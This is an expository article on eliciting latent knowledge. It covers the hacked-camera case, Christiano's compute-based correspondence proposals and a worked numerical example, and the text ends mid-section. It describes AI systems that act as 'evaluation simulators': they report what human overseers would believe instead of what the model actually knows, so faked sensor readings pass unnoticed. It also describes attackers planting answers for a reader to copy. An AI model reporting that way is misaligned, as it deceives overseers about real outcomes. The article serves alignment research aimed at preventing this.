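# Relating human probabilistic models to neural network computations: correspondences, explanations and their cost in compute

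## Two models of the same world and the correspondence between them

A neural network that predicts what a camera will record next computes a very large number of intermediate values. A person predicting the same recording thinks of cats, doors and furniture. Both may predict equally well but divide up the world differently, so that no single value inside the network represents the cat. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties in a model of the world. Researchers working on this problem look for a correspondence, which is a function that computes the value of a human concept from the values inside the network, and for an explanation of why the resulting values follow the probabilities the person expects.

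Two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have quite different internal parts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces this general difficulty to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point. The paper also lists evidence that minds tend to converge: small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, and neural networks seem to contain many representations that people recognise. How far a given network departs from human concepts is therefore an open empirical question.

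The practical worry is that observations can mislead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine developers who train a network to predict what cameras and other sensors will record, then search for actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so a faked outcome looks the same to the developers as a good one. The values inside the network may well differ between the two cases, and the developers would like to find out from the network which it is.

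### Latent variables, Bayes nets and activations

Someone looks out of the window in the morning and sees wet grass. It may have rained overnight, or the sprinkler may have run. Rain and sprinkler are latent variables, which means they are part of the person's model of the situation but the person does not observe them.

A Bayes net sets out such a model as a graph. An arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it directly, the arrows never form a loop, and each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point at it. Such a table is a conditional distribution. Suppose that it rains on 20% of nights, that the sprinkler (which has a poor rain sensor) runs on 10% of rainy nights and 50% of dry ones, and that the grass is wet exactly when at least one of the two has wetted it. The probability of any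 full combination of rain R, sprinkler S and grass G is then a product of table entries:

P(R, S, G) = P(R) · P(S | R) · P(G | R, S)

Bayesian inference reasons from an observation back to its causes. Rain falls on 20% of nights and always leaves the grass wet. The grass is also wet after half of the dry nights, or another 40% of all nights, so it is wet on 60% of mornings. A third of those mornings follow rain, so seeing wet grass should raise the person's probability of rain from 20% to about 33%.

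A Bayes net can represent a joint distribution with far fewer numbers than a full table. For ten yes-or-no variables, a full table has 1,024 entries, whereas a net in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 80. Inference in a compact net can still be slow, because the running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, which measures roughly how far the graph is from being a tree.

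The activations of a neural network, meaning the numbers that its units output while it processes an input, are variables in the same sense. When inputs are chosen at random, each activation varies and so has a probability distribution. Its parents are the earlier activations from which the network computes it. In most networks, the parents determine its value exactly and all the randomness comes from the input. The conditional distributions are then trivial, but the activations still form a Bayes net. However, the activations have no names. Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a network that runs a low-level simulation of physics. The facts about the cat are all in the simulated state, but extracting them requires a cat-classifier that operates on physical states instead of pixels.

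### The intended correspondence and the indirect one

In 2021 Christiano described the mismatch in a simple formal setup. He does not think human cognition works this way, but he used the setup to isolate a difficulty he expects in more realistic cases.

The human model is W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is a set of trajectories, each a history of the world, such as which rigid objects there are and how they move. P gives each trajectory a probability based on both how things start out (cars are probably on the road, fish in the ocean) and how they change, with most of the probability on trajectories that roughly obey Newton's laws. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O maps each trajectory to the observation it would produce. In the lawn example, S contains the combinations of rain and sprinkler, and Ω contains only wet and dry.

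The AI model has the same form, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), but shares only Ω with the human model. A member of S′ might describe small parts that drift continuously from one object to another, in which case W′ does not contain the number of objects in a bag. Or W′ might classify plants without a category for trees.

People ask their questions in the terms of W. Christiano writes Answer(q, p) for the natural-language answer to question q when p is the probability distribution over trajectories that describes what one believes. An idealised person who sees the video ω performs Bayesian inference and then answers:

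HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

What the developers want is different. They want inference in the AI model, followed by a translation c from S′ to S that groups parts into objects and sorts plants into the human categories:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Where several states s′ translate to the same human trajectory, their probabilities add up. The function c is the intended correspondence.

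HumanAnswer involves a correspondence too, an indirect one, which Christiano writes as c*:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The function c* takes a state s′ of the AI model, computes the video that this state would produce, and returns what a person would infer from the video. The result omits anything in s′ that leaves no trace in the video, as well as any trace that a person would misread. c* returns a probability distribution over human trajectories, whereas c returns a single trajectory.

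Let REAL be the situation where a cat is in the room and the camera shows it, and FAKE the situation where the room is empty and someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. REAL′ and FAKE′ are the matching states in the AI model. The intended correspondence maps REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE. The indirect correspondence maps both to REAL, or nearly so, because both produce a video of a cat and people think hacking is rare.

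Two models can make nearly the same predictions and still give different answers about what is in front of the camera, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in both models one cat video in 1,000 is a fake from a hacked camera, and about one in 1,000 has a faint flicker. In the human model the flicker is random noise, equally common in real and fake videos. In the AI model every fake flickers, but only one real video in 100,000 does. For a video without a flicker, HumanAnswer and IntendedAnswer both give a cat as the answer. For a video with a flicker, HumanAnswer still gives a 99.9% probability of a cat, while IntendedAnswer gives a probability of about 99% that the camera was hacked.

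*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and their positive feedback for the wrong behaviour spoiled the training. Lang and Forré write λ(ξ) for the degree to which each feature that the person cares about is present in a trajectory ξ, and ε(o) for the degree to which the person believes it is present after the observation o. The intended correspondence should give λ, whereas the indirect one gives ε. More cameras would not always make ε match λ, because a person can see the whole trajectory and still misjudge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which a person may read in full without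 being able to tell whether it is correct.

Even the intended correspondence, c, loses information. If the AI model contains bacteria and the human model does not, c drops the bacteria, and in the human model Alice falls ill at random. Christiano first thought this was a severe problem, because tiny machines that no human concept covers could be steering events. He later reasoned that events people cannot understand do harm only through consequences they can understand, so the problem is probably manageable, though he was not certain of this. He worried more about the corrupted camera, where c gives the right answer and c* gives the wrong one.

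### Why correct training answers do not decide between them

Training the network on questions with known answers does not guarantee that only IntendedAnswer fits those answers, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. They compare honest agents with evaluation simulators, agents whose answers match the best guess of whoever grades them. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A system trained on these labels may learn to predict whether code is correct, or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

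Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in the training situations but some elsewhere. If the training procedure is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is the evaluation simulator. The theorem assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables, so the ambiguity about which agent training will produce arises even without an ontology mismatch.

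The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between functions that fit the data equally well. Real training procedures favour some of these functions over others, and the outcome depends on which ones they favour.

### Short descriptions and cheap computations

The description length of a function is the number of bits needed to write it down in some fixed language. A simplicity prior gives a function of length L a probability proportional to 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the probability. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, does not literally apply this rule, but the rule is a common idealisation of which functions it tends to find. Description length is different from compute, which is the number of elementary operations needed to run the function. For example, a program that factors a 600-digit number by trying every smaller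 number fits on a few lines but would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. A printed table of squares is long, but looking up an entry takes very few operations.

Christiano argues that a simplicity prior may well give more weight to c* than to c. A system that has learned to predict videos already contains W′, so the comparison depends on how many bits each route adds for question answering. The intended route requires c, which has to specify which arrangements of small parts count as a cat, a tree, and everything else in the human vocabulary. The indirect route requires P, O and an inference procedure. The procedure adds few bits, because Bayes' rule and a search over trajectories take up the same few lines whatever the subject. P and O are longer, but the system already contains much of the information needed to specify them. W and W′ describe the same world, so W takes fewer bits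 to specify once W′ is available, and a network that predicts people's behaviour already has to represent a good part of what they believe.

He adds that people may have arrived at the human model W, in effect, by searching for simple models that predict well. If so, a simplicity prior is close to the most efficient way to specify W. There is no particular reason to expect the same of c, which has to connect the human concepts to whatever variables the network learned.

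Under a simplicity prior, a small difference in length can determine which system is more probable. For a related problem, in which a network learns to predict what people would say, Christiano used made-up figures of a trillion bits for the model of the world, 10,000 bits for an honest translation into natural language, and 1,000 bits for a pointer to the human's likely answer. The extra 9,000 bits are less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but they make the honest system less probable by a factor of 2^9000.

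A larger AI model can also make c longer, with no obvious limit, while the human model stays the same. This is less clear if the people have AI helpers that build better sensors, since HumanAnswer must then include everything the helpers observe. Christiano considered making observations so complex to gather that the intended route would become the shorter one, but he suspected that a system could usually find a simple way to summarise what the helpers do.

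Christiano had doubts about the whole argument. Comparing the lengths properly requires concrete examples of W, W′ and c, and he had not worked any out. He thought someone should spend a good amount of time on specific examples to confirm that the problem is real. He also saw that the bits used to specify c might be offset by savings elsewhere. W′ and c together mostly determine W, so a system that already has c could save many of those bits when it has to specify what people believe. The scoring of answers could also change the outcome. HumanAnswer spreads its probability over every trajectory that fits the video, so a score that penalises uncertainty might favour IntendedAnswer.

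The translation c may also be simpler than assumed in the argument. Lang and Forré study linear translations, in which each human feature is a weighted sum of another model's features. They note the resemblance to sparse autoencoders, which map the activations of language models linearly onto features that people can interpret. Even a linear translation can be long, though, since one that computes 1,000 human features from 10,000 activations has ten million weights. It takes little compute to run but many bits to write down, so it would do far better under a penalty on compute than under a penalty on bits.

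Christiano looked for a way to tell c from c* without counting bits. REAL′ has neighbours in which the cat sits a little to the left, and FAKE′ has neighbours in which the hacking has partly failed and the picture looks wrong. The intended correspondence, c, sends neighbours to neighbours, but the indirect one, c*, sends FAKE′ to REAL and a slightly botched version of FAKE′ to somewhere near FAKE, so a small change becomes a large jump. One could therefore require that a change t, such as turning the camera slightly to the left, has the same effect before and after translation: c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)), where f′ carries out the change in the AI model and f in the human one. But f′ also has to be learned, and Christiano found no way to learn it without using c*.

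### When a translation must exist

So far we have assumed that c exists and only has to be found. Wentworth and Lorell ask when it is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents, which here can be the person and the network, that give the same probabilities to two observable quantities X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. They prove that the person's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the network's, whatever the network's may be, if and only if the person's also satisfies redundancy, which means that one can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent when X₁ and X₂ are the detailed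 states of two distant portions of the gas, because one can work out the temperature from either portion and the two portions are independent given the temperature.

If X₁ and X₂ each reveal the temperature, they share that information. The network's latent variable must contain whatever they share, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given that variable. Conversely, a network could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, so a concept that can be translated into every possible network must be readable from X₁. By the same argument, it must also be readable from X₂.

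This guarantees that a correspondence exists for some concepts, but leaves open how long it is and how much compute it takes. It also helps little with a hacked camera. A concept whose value can be read off the observations has the same value in any two situations that look the same. So if the observations are videos, no exact natural latent separates REAL from FAKE when the two videos are identical. Wentworth and Lorell allow approximations, but they measure the error as an average. If one cat video in a thousand is fake, a viewer has about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the cat, so the cat's presence can count as readable from the video even though the reading is wrong in every fake.

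### The correspondence and the explanation

Suppose a function reads values for "dog", "cat" and "barking" off a network's activations, and in the human model dogs usually bark at cats. The correspondence is correct only if these values really track dogs, cats and barking. Even if they do, we still need an explanation of why the value for barking is usually on when the other two are. We can run the network on many inputs and count how often this relation holds, but the count does not show which part of the computation produces it or whether it would persist on inputs unlike those in the sample.

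A correspondence can also be wrong and reproduce the human probabilities perfectly. Assume that both models give every video the same probability. Draw a state s′ from the AI model, compute its video, and draw a human trajectory s from c*(s′). The probability of ending up with a given s is

Σ_ω P(ω) · P(s | O(s) = ω) = P(s)

which is exactly what the human model says. Every conditional probability that the person expects will hold among the values that c* returns, including the probability that dogs bark at cats, and it will hold however many cameras someone has hacked. The intended correspondence may even fit less well, because people's expectations about the world are not accurate. Agreement with the human probabilities therefore cannot be the only test, and in another proposal of 2021 Christiano added the compute that the correspondence and its explanation require.

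Explanations differ in how much certainty they give. A proof derives a property of the network by steps that hold without exception, so no later discovery can overturn it. A heuristic explanation may assume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a dependence between them, which can change its conclusion. Both can start from the network's weights instead of samples of its behaviour, which is useful when the behaviour is rare. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim of estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure without first having to observe one in testing.

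The lawn is a small example of the difference. If two neighbours each have wet grass on 60% of mornings, a heuristic estimate of the probability that both lawns are wet is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The estimate rises to 40% once we consider that the same rain falls on both lawns, while still treating the sprinklers as independent on dry nights.

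## A 2021 proposal: choose the correspondence that is cheapest to compute and explain

In 2021 Christiano wrote a series of informal notes on choosing a correspondence by how much compute it needs, ignoring its description length. The indirect correspondence c* is short to describe but takes a lot of compute to run, so it loses its advantage if only compute counts. Christiano revised the idea several times, usually after noticing another computation that needs little compute and would fit the training answers but be wrong elsewhere.

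### A fast reader attached to the network

The proposal starts with a network F that has already learned to predict an outcome Y from an input X. Z(X) is the set of all activations that F computes on X. Developers train a second program E, the reader, which takes Z(X) and a question Q and returns an answer, E(Z(X), Q). They choose the reader that uses the fewest operations among those that answer the training questions well.

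In one of his examples, an opaque module inside F produces statements in an internal language by something like intuition, and F then draws logical conclusions from them. The reader has to translate the conclusions into English. F must be able to parse its internal language to reason in it, so there is a fast way to read that language. But during training, the parts of F that write the language and the parts that read it adapt to each other, whereas E has to work from a fixed record. F may also use the same weights many times, which keeps its description short but makes it slow, and a fast reader might need to work quite differently.

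A preference for speed should also discourage simulating a person, because running the simulation for every question is slow. Building the facts about how people answer questions directly into E would be faster, however many bits it took.

Christiano called the approach "kind of silly" and saw a serious problem with it. F predicts a world with people in it, and while predicting them it may compute the answers that a person would give. E could then copy those answers with very little computation. Someone in the simulated world might happen to be thinking about the same questions, or an attacker might write down answers that are right on the training questions and wrong later, hoping that E will learn to copy them. F does not receive the question Q, so it would need to compute answers to everything that developers might ask. A long description of the scene in plain English would be enough,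 because E could look up most answers in it. Christiano did not know how likely any of this was, but he did not want to rely on F never computing something that E could copy.

His more fundamental objection was that the method would be unstable. E and the model of people inside F both need some of the same information, such as what words mean, and a reader chosen for speed alone has its own copy. The method depends on keeping such duplicates, which training tends to remove. He later decided that this objection does not apply when the task is only to match two models of the world.

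### Counting the upstream computation

Suppose the attacker sees a cat in the room and writes "There is a cat in the room" in a description meant for E to copy. F must first compute the cat's state and then use it to predict that sentence, so the cat's state is upstream of the sentence. One could penalise E for all the compute behind its answer, including the compute inside F. E would then be penalised for simulating both the cat and the attacker if it read the sentence, but only for simulating the cat if it read the cat's state.

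F is unlikely to be the fastest way to compute what it computes. If training favours short descriptions, a longer program may well get the same results with fewer operations. In that case, if all upstream compute is counted, the reader that needs the least compute ignores F's intermediate activations and runs the faster program from the beginning. Its answers then describe its own simulation, so the developers learn nothing about the variables that F uses. Christiano set the approach aside for a while because of this problem.

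### Justifying what people already believe

When he returned to it, he added justifications to the search. People know many facts and probabilistic relationships in their own terms, such as that dogs bark at cats. The developers would look for a correspondence c from F to the human concepts together with a set of justifications, each showing that the translated values satisfy one of these relationships. A justification might simulate ice in a hot place and check that it melts, or sample situations with dogs and cats and check that the dogs bark.

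The correspondence c must map the human concept of "the observations" to F's output. It is otherwise unrestricted, and its length is not penalized. The developers choose c and the justifications so that the justifications take as little compute as possible. This indirectly limits the compute needed for c, since a justification has to apply c to the situations it simulates.

This could remove the incentive to recompute everything. Many human concepts are about observations (people know what cats look like), so a faster simulation F′ would still have to be related to F's output. The justifications would need to show that the observations in F′ agree with those in F, which takes a lot of compute.

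But Christiano had not settled what counts as a justification, and an obvious choice would make the scheme fail. If each justification simulates all of F, it also simulates any people inside F. Using what those people say then requires no extra computation, so the problem of copied answers returns. He thought probably nothing like this would work, though he was more optimistic than a week earlier.

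### The formal algorithm

Christiano then gave a more precise version in which the human model and the AI model are both Bayes nets. He writes v for a variable in the human model and pa(v) for its parents. Both nets have some variables marked as observations.

For each human variable v, the correspondence specifies a set of variables in the AI model and a function. The set, N_AI(v), is called the neighbourhood of v and is sufficient to determine v. The function, f_v, maps the values of those variables to a value of v. For observation variables, f_v must be the identity, so the video is the same in both models.

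An explanation is a further set of AI variables, E_AI(v), one set for each human variable. It must contain N_AI(v), and also N_AI(u) for every parent u of v, because otherwise one could not compute v and its parents from it. Checking an explanation takes the following steps:

1. Find the variables in E_AI(v) that have at least one parent outside E_AI(v), and give them values uniformly at random.
2. Sample the remaining variables in E_AI(v) from their distributions in the AI model, given the values of their parents.
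3. Apply the functions f to get the value of v and of each of its parents in the human model.
4. Over many such samples, work out how often v takes each value for each combination of its parents' values.

The resulting distribution must be exactly P(v | pa(v)), the one in the human model. Among all the correspondences and explanations that meet this condition, the algorithm selects those with the lowest total cost:

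total cost = Σ_v [ compute to evaluate f_v + Σ_{x ∈ E_AI(v)} compute to sample x ]

No term in this sum is measured in bits. Christiano wondered whether f_v should also have to agree with some training data about v, but left the question open.

The lawn example, with rain R, sprinkler S and grass G, shows how the conditions work. Suppose the AI model has four variables. The weather pattern k has five equally likely values, and only pattern 5 brings rain. The sprinkler's sensor state m has ten equally likely values. The flow h in the sprinkler pipe is either on or off. Under pattern 5 it is on only if m = 1, and under the other patterns it is on if m is 5 or less. The observation g is "wet" if k = 5 or h is on, and "dry" otherwise. In the natural correspondence, k determines R, h determines S, and G equals g.

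For rain, E_AI(R) needs only k, and rain falls in 20% of the samples, as it should. For the sprinkler, E_AI(S) must contain h, and also k because rain is a parent of S in the human model. It must also contain m. Without m, step 1 sets h at random, so the sprinkler runs on half of all nights, whether or not it rains. In the human model, it runs on 50% of dry nights but only 10% of rainy ones.

For the grass, E_AI(G) must contain g, k and h, but this time it can leave out m. Step 1 again sets h at random, so the sprinkler runs too often on rainy nights, but this doesn't matter because the test only checks how the grass depends on rain and sprinkler. An explanation can therefore omit much of the full simulation. The variable k is in all three explanations, so the total includes the compute for k three times.

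The identity condition on observations rules out many accidental matches. Suppose the AI model also contained a variable for whether the neighbour's dog slept outside, which happened on 20% of nights, independently of the weather. If f_R read that variable, P(R) would be correct. But in the human model the grass is always wet after rain, and g would often be dry after nights when the dog slept outside, so the explanation for the grass would fail.

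### Why the wrong correspondences should cost more

Christiano first checked this algorithm against the indirect correspondence. In that correspondence, f_v must compute the video and then search for trajectories that could have produced it, separately for each variable v. This takes a lot of compute, which a short description no longer offsets.

The explanations also require more compute. In the lawn example, an indirect f_R would read g and a random number, and return "rain" on a third of wet mornings. If E_AI(R) contains g but none of its parents, step 1 makes the grass wet in half the samples, so f_R returns "rain" in one sixth of them instead of one fifth. To get one fifth, the explanation has to include the variables that make the grass wet on 60% of mornings. With a video instead of a lawn, every explanation would have to include the entire process that generates the video. Christiano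 thought this might require even more compute than the inference, but he did not want to rely on it because a later version of the scheme might change it.

If the AI model contains a guard who can see into the room and always correctly notes down whether a cat is there, f_v can read the guard's notebook with almost no compute. But if E_AI(v) contains only the notebook, its entries are random, and those for cats, dogs and barking are unrelated. To recover the expected relation between them, the explanation must include the room and whatever happens in the guard's eyes and brain. It takes less compute overall for f_v to recognise the cat directly from the state of the room, because the total then includes the work of recognition only once, in f_v. With the notebook, the guard's brain would be part of the explanation for the cat and again part of the explanation for everything that depends on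 the cat, such as the barking.

This argument works only if each variable is explained separately. If one simulation of the guard could serve every variable with no extra compute, reading the notebook would again take the least compute. The argument also requires that the guard see the room itself. If the guard only watches the camera feed, carrying out the guard's reasoning inside f_v is the indirect correspondence again, and the comparison has to rely on the compute used for inference. For questions about the guard, the explanation may have to include the guard anyway.

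The other failure was to ignore F's intermediate variables and compute everything anew with a faster simulation F′. This works well for latent variables, because N_AI(v) contains only the starting values of the simulation, f_v runs F′, and the explanation needs nothing else. For the observation, however, f must be the identity, and the video has to be the one that F produces. Explaining why a cat in F′ corresponds to a picture of a cat in F therefore requires running F all the way to the video, in addition to running F′. The intended correspondence also needs F's computation of the video, but it can identify the cat from the variables in that computation without running a second simulation.

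Christiano was less sure of this last argument. The intended correspondence is preferred only because F′ duplicates work, and F′ could leave out whatever does not affect the variables it has to compute. The functions f_v for different variables might repeat much of the same simulation, which would make recomputing take even more compute, but he did not know whether this would hold if the problem were set up differently.

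### Christiano's active ingredients and his confidence

He listed three "active ingredients". First, a correspondence must be fast to compute rather than simple, and almost nothing else is required of it. Second, different properties have separate correspondences that cannot share much computation, so one big simulation cannot serve for all of them. Third, the explanations must account for correlations, so anyone who uses a copy of the answers found inside the network must also reproduce the computation that led to the copy.

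Dropping simplicity altogether goes much further than the usual speed prior, which treats doubling the running time as equivalent to adding one bit to the program. Under that prior, 100 extra bits weigh as much as a running time 2^100 times longer, so in practice it still mostly favors short programs. The indirect correspondence could require a great deal of inference and still be preferred if its program were even a few hundred bits shorter.

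After writing down the algorithm, Christiano was "significantly more optimistic" that something like it would work, though he still considered this less likely than not. He knew of several problems with it, including its requirement that the human probabilities come out exactly. He planned next to look for cases in which the three ingredients are not sufficient. In particular, he wanted to know whether generating the video and then doing inference in the human model might sometimes take less compute after all.

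### Charging for consistency

Christiano also sketched a looser version that does not require either model to be a Bayes net. It fits a function f to a large set of questions and answers about latent structure, and minimises

error on the questions + compute needed to verify that f is consistent

Consistency here means that f's answers to different questions fit together. If they often include a dog and a cat in the room, they should also include barking about as often as people would expect. The hope is that f will then match the human probabilities, or at least those people feel strongly about, without a separate requirement to match them.

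It is unclear how to weigh the two terms. Christiano thought that choosing any f on the Pareto frontier would avoid most of the bad correspondences. An f is on this frontier if no other f has a smaller error without being harder to verify, or is easier to verify without having a larger error. He expected this version to handle overlapping explanations better. But he had no precise definition of consistency, and he did not know what would happen if f only had to be approximately consistent. It was also unclear what would count as verifying it, which he regarded as a philosophical problem that the Bayes-net algorithm shares.

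A condition of this kind can be easy to meet. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a set of notes from a week of work with Christiano, considers a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and a map C that translates the full grid into a coarser human description. One natural condition is that translating a grid and then predicting the next step gives the same result as advancing the grid and then translating it. A map that sends every grid to the empty grid satisfies this, because an empty grid stays empty. If the condition also penalises uncertainty, it favours maps into whichever parts of the human model are most predictable, even if the translation has little to do with what is on the grid. In Christiano's looser version, the error on the questions would have to rule out such maps. In the Bayes-net algorithm, the empty-grid map fails because the observations have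 to stay the same.

Another variant uses circuits, which are fixed arrangements of elementary operations that use no part twice. A circuit's description grows with the number of operations, so minimizing its length is nearly the same as minimizing compute. Christiano proposed to learn a circuit C(X) that outputs an entire set of beliefs at once. The beliefs must be consistent even where people cannot tell the right answer, and the beliefs about Y must match F's prediction. The search would balance the circuit's size against the usefulness of its answers. The intended circuit follows F's computation and translates the intermediate results into natural language.

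To test the proposal, Christiano imagined that F's model of the world contains a slip of paper with plausible answers written on it. If nothing on the slip affects Y, the smallest circuit leaves out the slip and directly does the computation that produced the writing. The slip does affect Y if someone reads it and acts on it. If it already states Y correctly, the circuit can again leave out the slip and keep the computation behind it. Otherwise, the circuit must output the slip's answers together with facts about what happened because of it. He thought there was a pretty good chance that the answers and facts would contradict each other somewhere. He again wrote that probably nothing like this could work, but he counted the proposal as one of two still under consideration, along with the one based on justifications.

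### Lining up two models

Christiano compared this work to interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of neural networks compute. Interpretability researchers look at a neuron and try to make sense of it, or start from a concept and look for neurons that compute it. They usually have grounds for accepting an interpretation other than its being the shortest function that fits some labelled examples, and Christiano wanted to use such grounds to match the parts of the AI model with the parts of the human model. He thought his notes might look in retrospect like a theory of what interpretability should do, including when the correspondence is very complicated and researchers want a much more complete understanding of the network. He wavered on how strong the comparison was.

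He had originally treated copying a model of a person and translating through the video as separate problems, but increasingly expected that one method would solve both. A good match would connect "There is a cat in the room" to a particular part of the computation, rather than let the system predict the cat in any way it could, including by predicting what a person would say. Compute and locality (how close together the relevant variables are) seemed central to a good match, but he warned that a naive preference for low compute or for locality could make copying much worse, because a written answer inside the network takes little compute to read and is all in one place.

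*Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, the post in which Christiano introduced c and c*, already contained the start of this idea. If two models of the world are both reasonable, we expect a mapping between them to exist, and we might learn more about the mapping from our reasons for expecting it. In the later notes, he suggested that a good correspondence should be nearly unique. People can see different faces in the same cloud, but once a correspondence has to cover dogs, people and what the people say about the dogs, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for two quite different correspondences to fit equally well. Some ambiguity would remain, for instance between identical twins or over the exact boundary of an object, but Christiano did not mind this because developers could look at all the options.

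Causal structure might also help identify the intended correspondence. Suppose that in the human model A causes B and B causes C, so A and C are independent once B is known. The indirect correspondence infers all three from a video, and people sometimes get B wrong. If the video also carries some information about A and C, their inferred values may stay correlated even when the inferred value of B is fixed. One could then prefer the correspondence with fewer of these unexpected correlations. But the intended correspondence also has some, because coarse human categories leave out details that connect A to C. Christiano concluded that none of the independencies people believe in hold exactly, and that some may hold only in familiar situations, although he thought the problem looked approachable.

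## The proposal tested on a cat, a camera and a tampered picture

Christiano described his algorithm without working through a numerical example. He also left open whether inferring human concepts from the observations might sometimes take less compute than translating them from the AI model. This section uses a simple example, a room with a cat and a camera, to work through the algorithm in numbers and examine that question. The example and its numbers are invented and do not come from Christiano.

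### Two cells and a hacked camera

In the AI model, the room has two cells, A1 and A2, and each contains a cat with probability 0.2. With probability 0.1 someone has hacked the camera (H = 1), and a hacked camera always shows a cat. The three variables are independent. The picture shows a cat if A1, A2 or H is 1. Computing the picture takes two gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no values into one. The AI model does not store the result of the first gate, so it has no variable for "a cat in either cell".

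The human model has only two latent variables, C for a cat and T for tampering, and the picture shows a cat if C or T is 1. C is 1 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and T is 1 with probability 0.1. In both models, the picture shows a cat with probability 1 − 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.424.

Each variable drawn at random and each gate counts as 1 unit of compute, and copying or negating a value counts as 0. The intended correspondence sets C to "A1 or A2" and T to H. The explanation for C samples the two cells and uses 2 units, and the explanation for T samples H and uses 1. The explanation for the picture needs the cells, H and the two gates, so it uses 5. The function for C adds one gate, bringing the total to 9. No deterministic correspondence that passes the test has a lower total.

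Suppose that the AI model also writes a note M, which is 1 if either cell has a cat, and that the picture does not depend on the note. Reading C from M takes no gates. But if the explanation for C contained only M, the algorithm would draw M uniformly and there would be a cat half the time. The explanation therefore has to include both cells and the gate that computes M, so it adds 3 to the total. The explanation for the picture has to include the same gate again and adds 6. Tampering adds 1, so the total is 10. Reading the note saves one gate in the function but adds two to the explanations.

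### Drawing the cat from the picture

The simplest indirect correspondence sets C equal to the picture. It fails the test because C would then be 1 with probability 0.424 instead of 0.36. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator would behave this way because it gives the evaluator's best guess. A person who sees a cat in the picture thinks there is a cat in the room with probability 0.36/0.424, or about 0.849, so their best guess is always "cat" and the simulator reports cats too often.

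A randomised correspondence avoids this mistake. When the picture shows an empty room, it sets C and T to 0. When the picture shows a cat, it draws C and T together from the probabilities that a person would give:

- a cat and no tampering: 0.764
- tampering and no cat: 0.151
- both: 0.085

Over all pictures, C is 1 with probability 0.424 × 0.849 = 0.36, and T is 1 with probability 0.424 × 0.236 = 0.1. The picture shows a cat exactly when at least one of them is 1. Every conditional distribution matches the human model exactly. Drawing C and T together matters because separate draws would leave about 11.5% of the cat pictures with neither a cat nor tampering to explain them.

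This correspondence still gives wrong values in the cases that matter, where the room is empty and the camera is hacked. These make up 6.4% of all cases. It returns a cat in 85% of them, while the intended correspondence returns a cat in none.

Randomised functions extend the original scheme, in which each function returns a single value for given inputs. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) already translated between two models with a function that returns a probability distribution over states. Allowing only deterministic functions would not help much in a large network, because many of its activations can stand in for random numbers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes this trick as a counterexample to proposals that reward a question-answering system for giving varied answers. The system can use the network's internal state as a random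 seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the observations.

So only the amount of compute used can exclude the randomised indirect correspondence. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't prevent this exclusion, because the theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, and the compute a function uses depends on how it works inside.

The compute for the inference, g, is 6. T takes one random draw and one gate, and C takes two of each because its function has to repeat the draw for T first. The explanation for C must get the frequency of cat pictures right. If it contained only the picture, half the pictures would show a cat, and C would be 1 with probability 0.425. The explanation therefore includes everything that produces the picture, which takes 5 units of compute. The explanation for T does too, and takes the same amount.

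In this example, the picture's explanation can leave this process out, because the drawn values of C and T always agree with the picture, however often it shows a cat. The explanation only has to draw the picture uniformly at random, which takes 1 unit of compute. The total is then 11 + g, or 17. It would be 15 + g if all three explanations had to include the process, as Christiano expected.

| | Intended | Reading the note | Randomised indirect |
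|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the cat | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Explanation for tampering | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Explanation for the picture | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Functions | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 17 |

### When inference takes less compute than translation

A larger version of the example has K cells. The picture takes r gates to compute, and the human concept C takes q gates to compute from the cells. T still equals H.

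As long as the picture shows a cat exactly when C or T is 1, the intended correspondence always takes less compute than the indirect one, by at least g + 1, however large the AI model is. The intended total is 2K + 2 + r + q, and the indirect total is 2K + 3 + 2r + g. We can compute C by running the picture's computation with H set to 0, so q never has to be larger than r.

This changes if the picture gives only weak evidence about the concept. Let C now stand for whether the cat is ill, which is a complicated function of the cells, and let the picture show whether the cat is lying down. In the human model, C and T determine only how probable each picture is. Suppose people have these probabilities exactly right, so that both correspondences pass the test.

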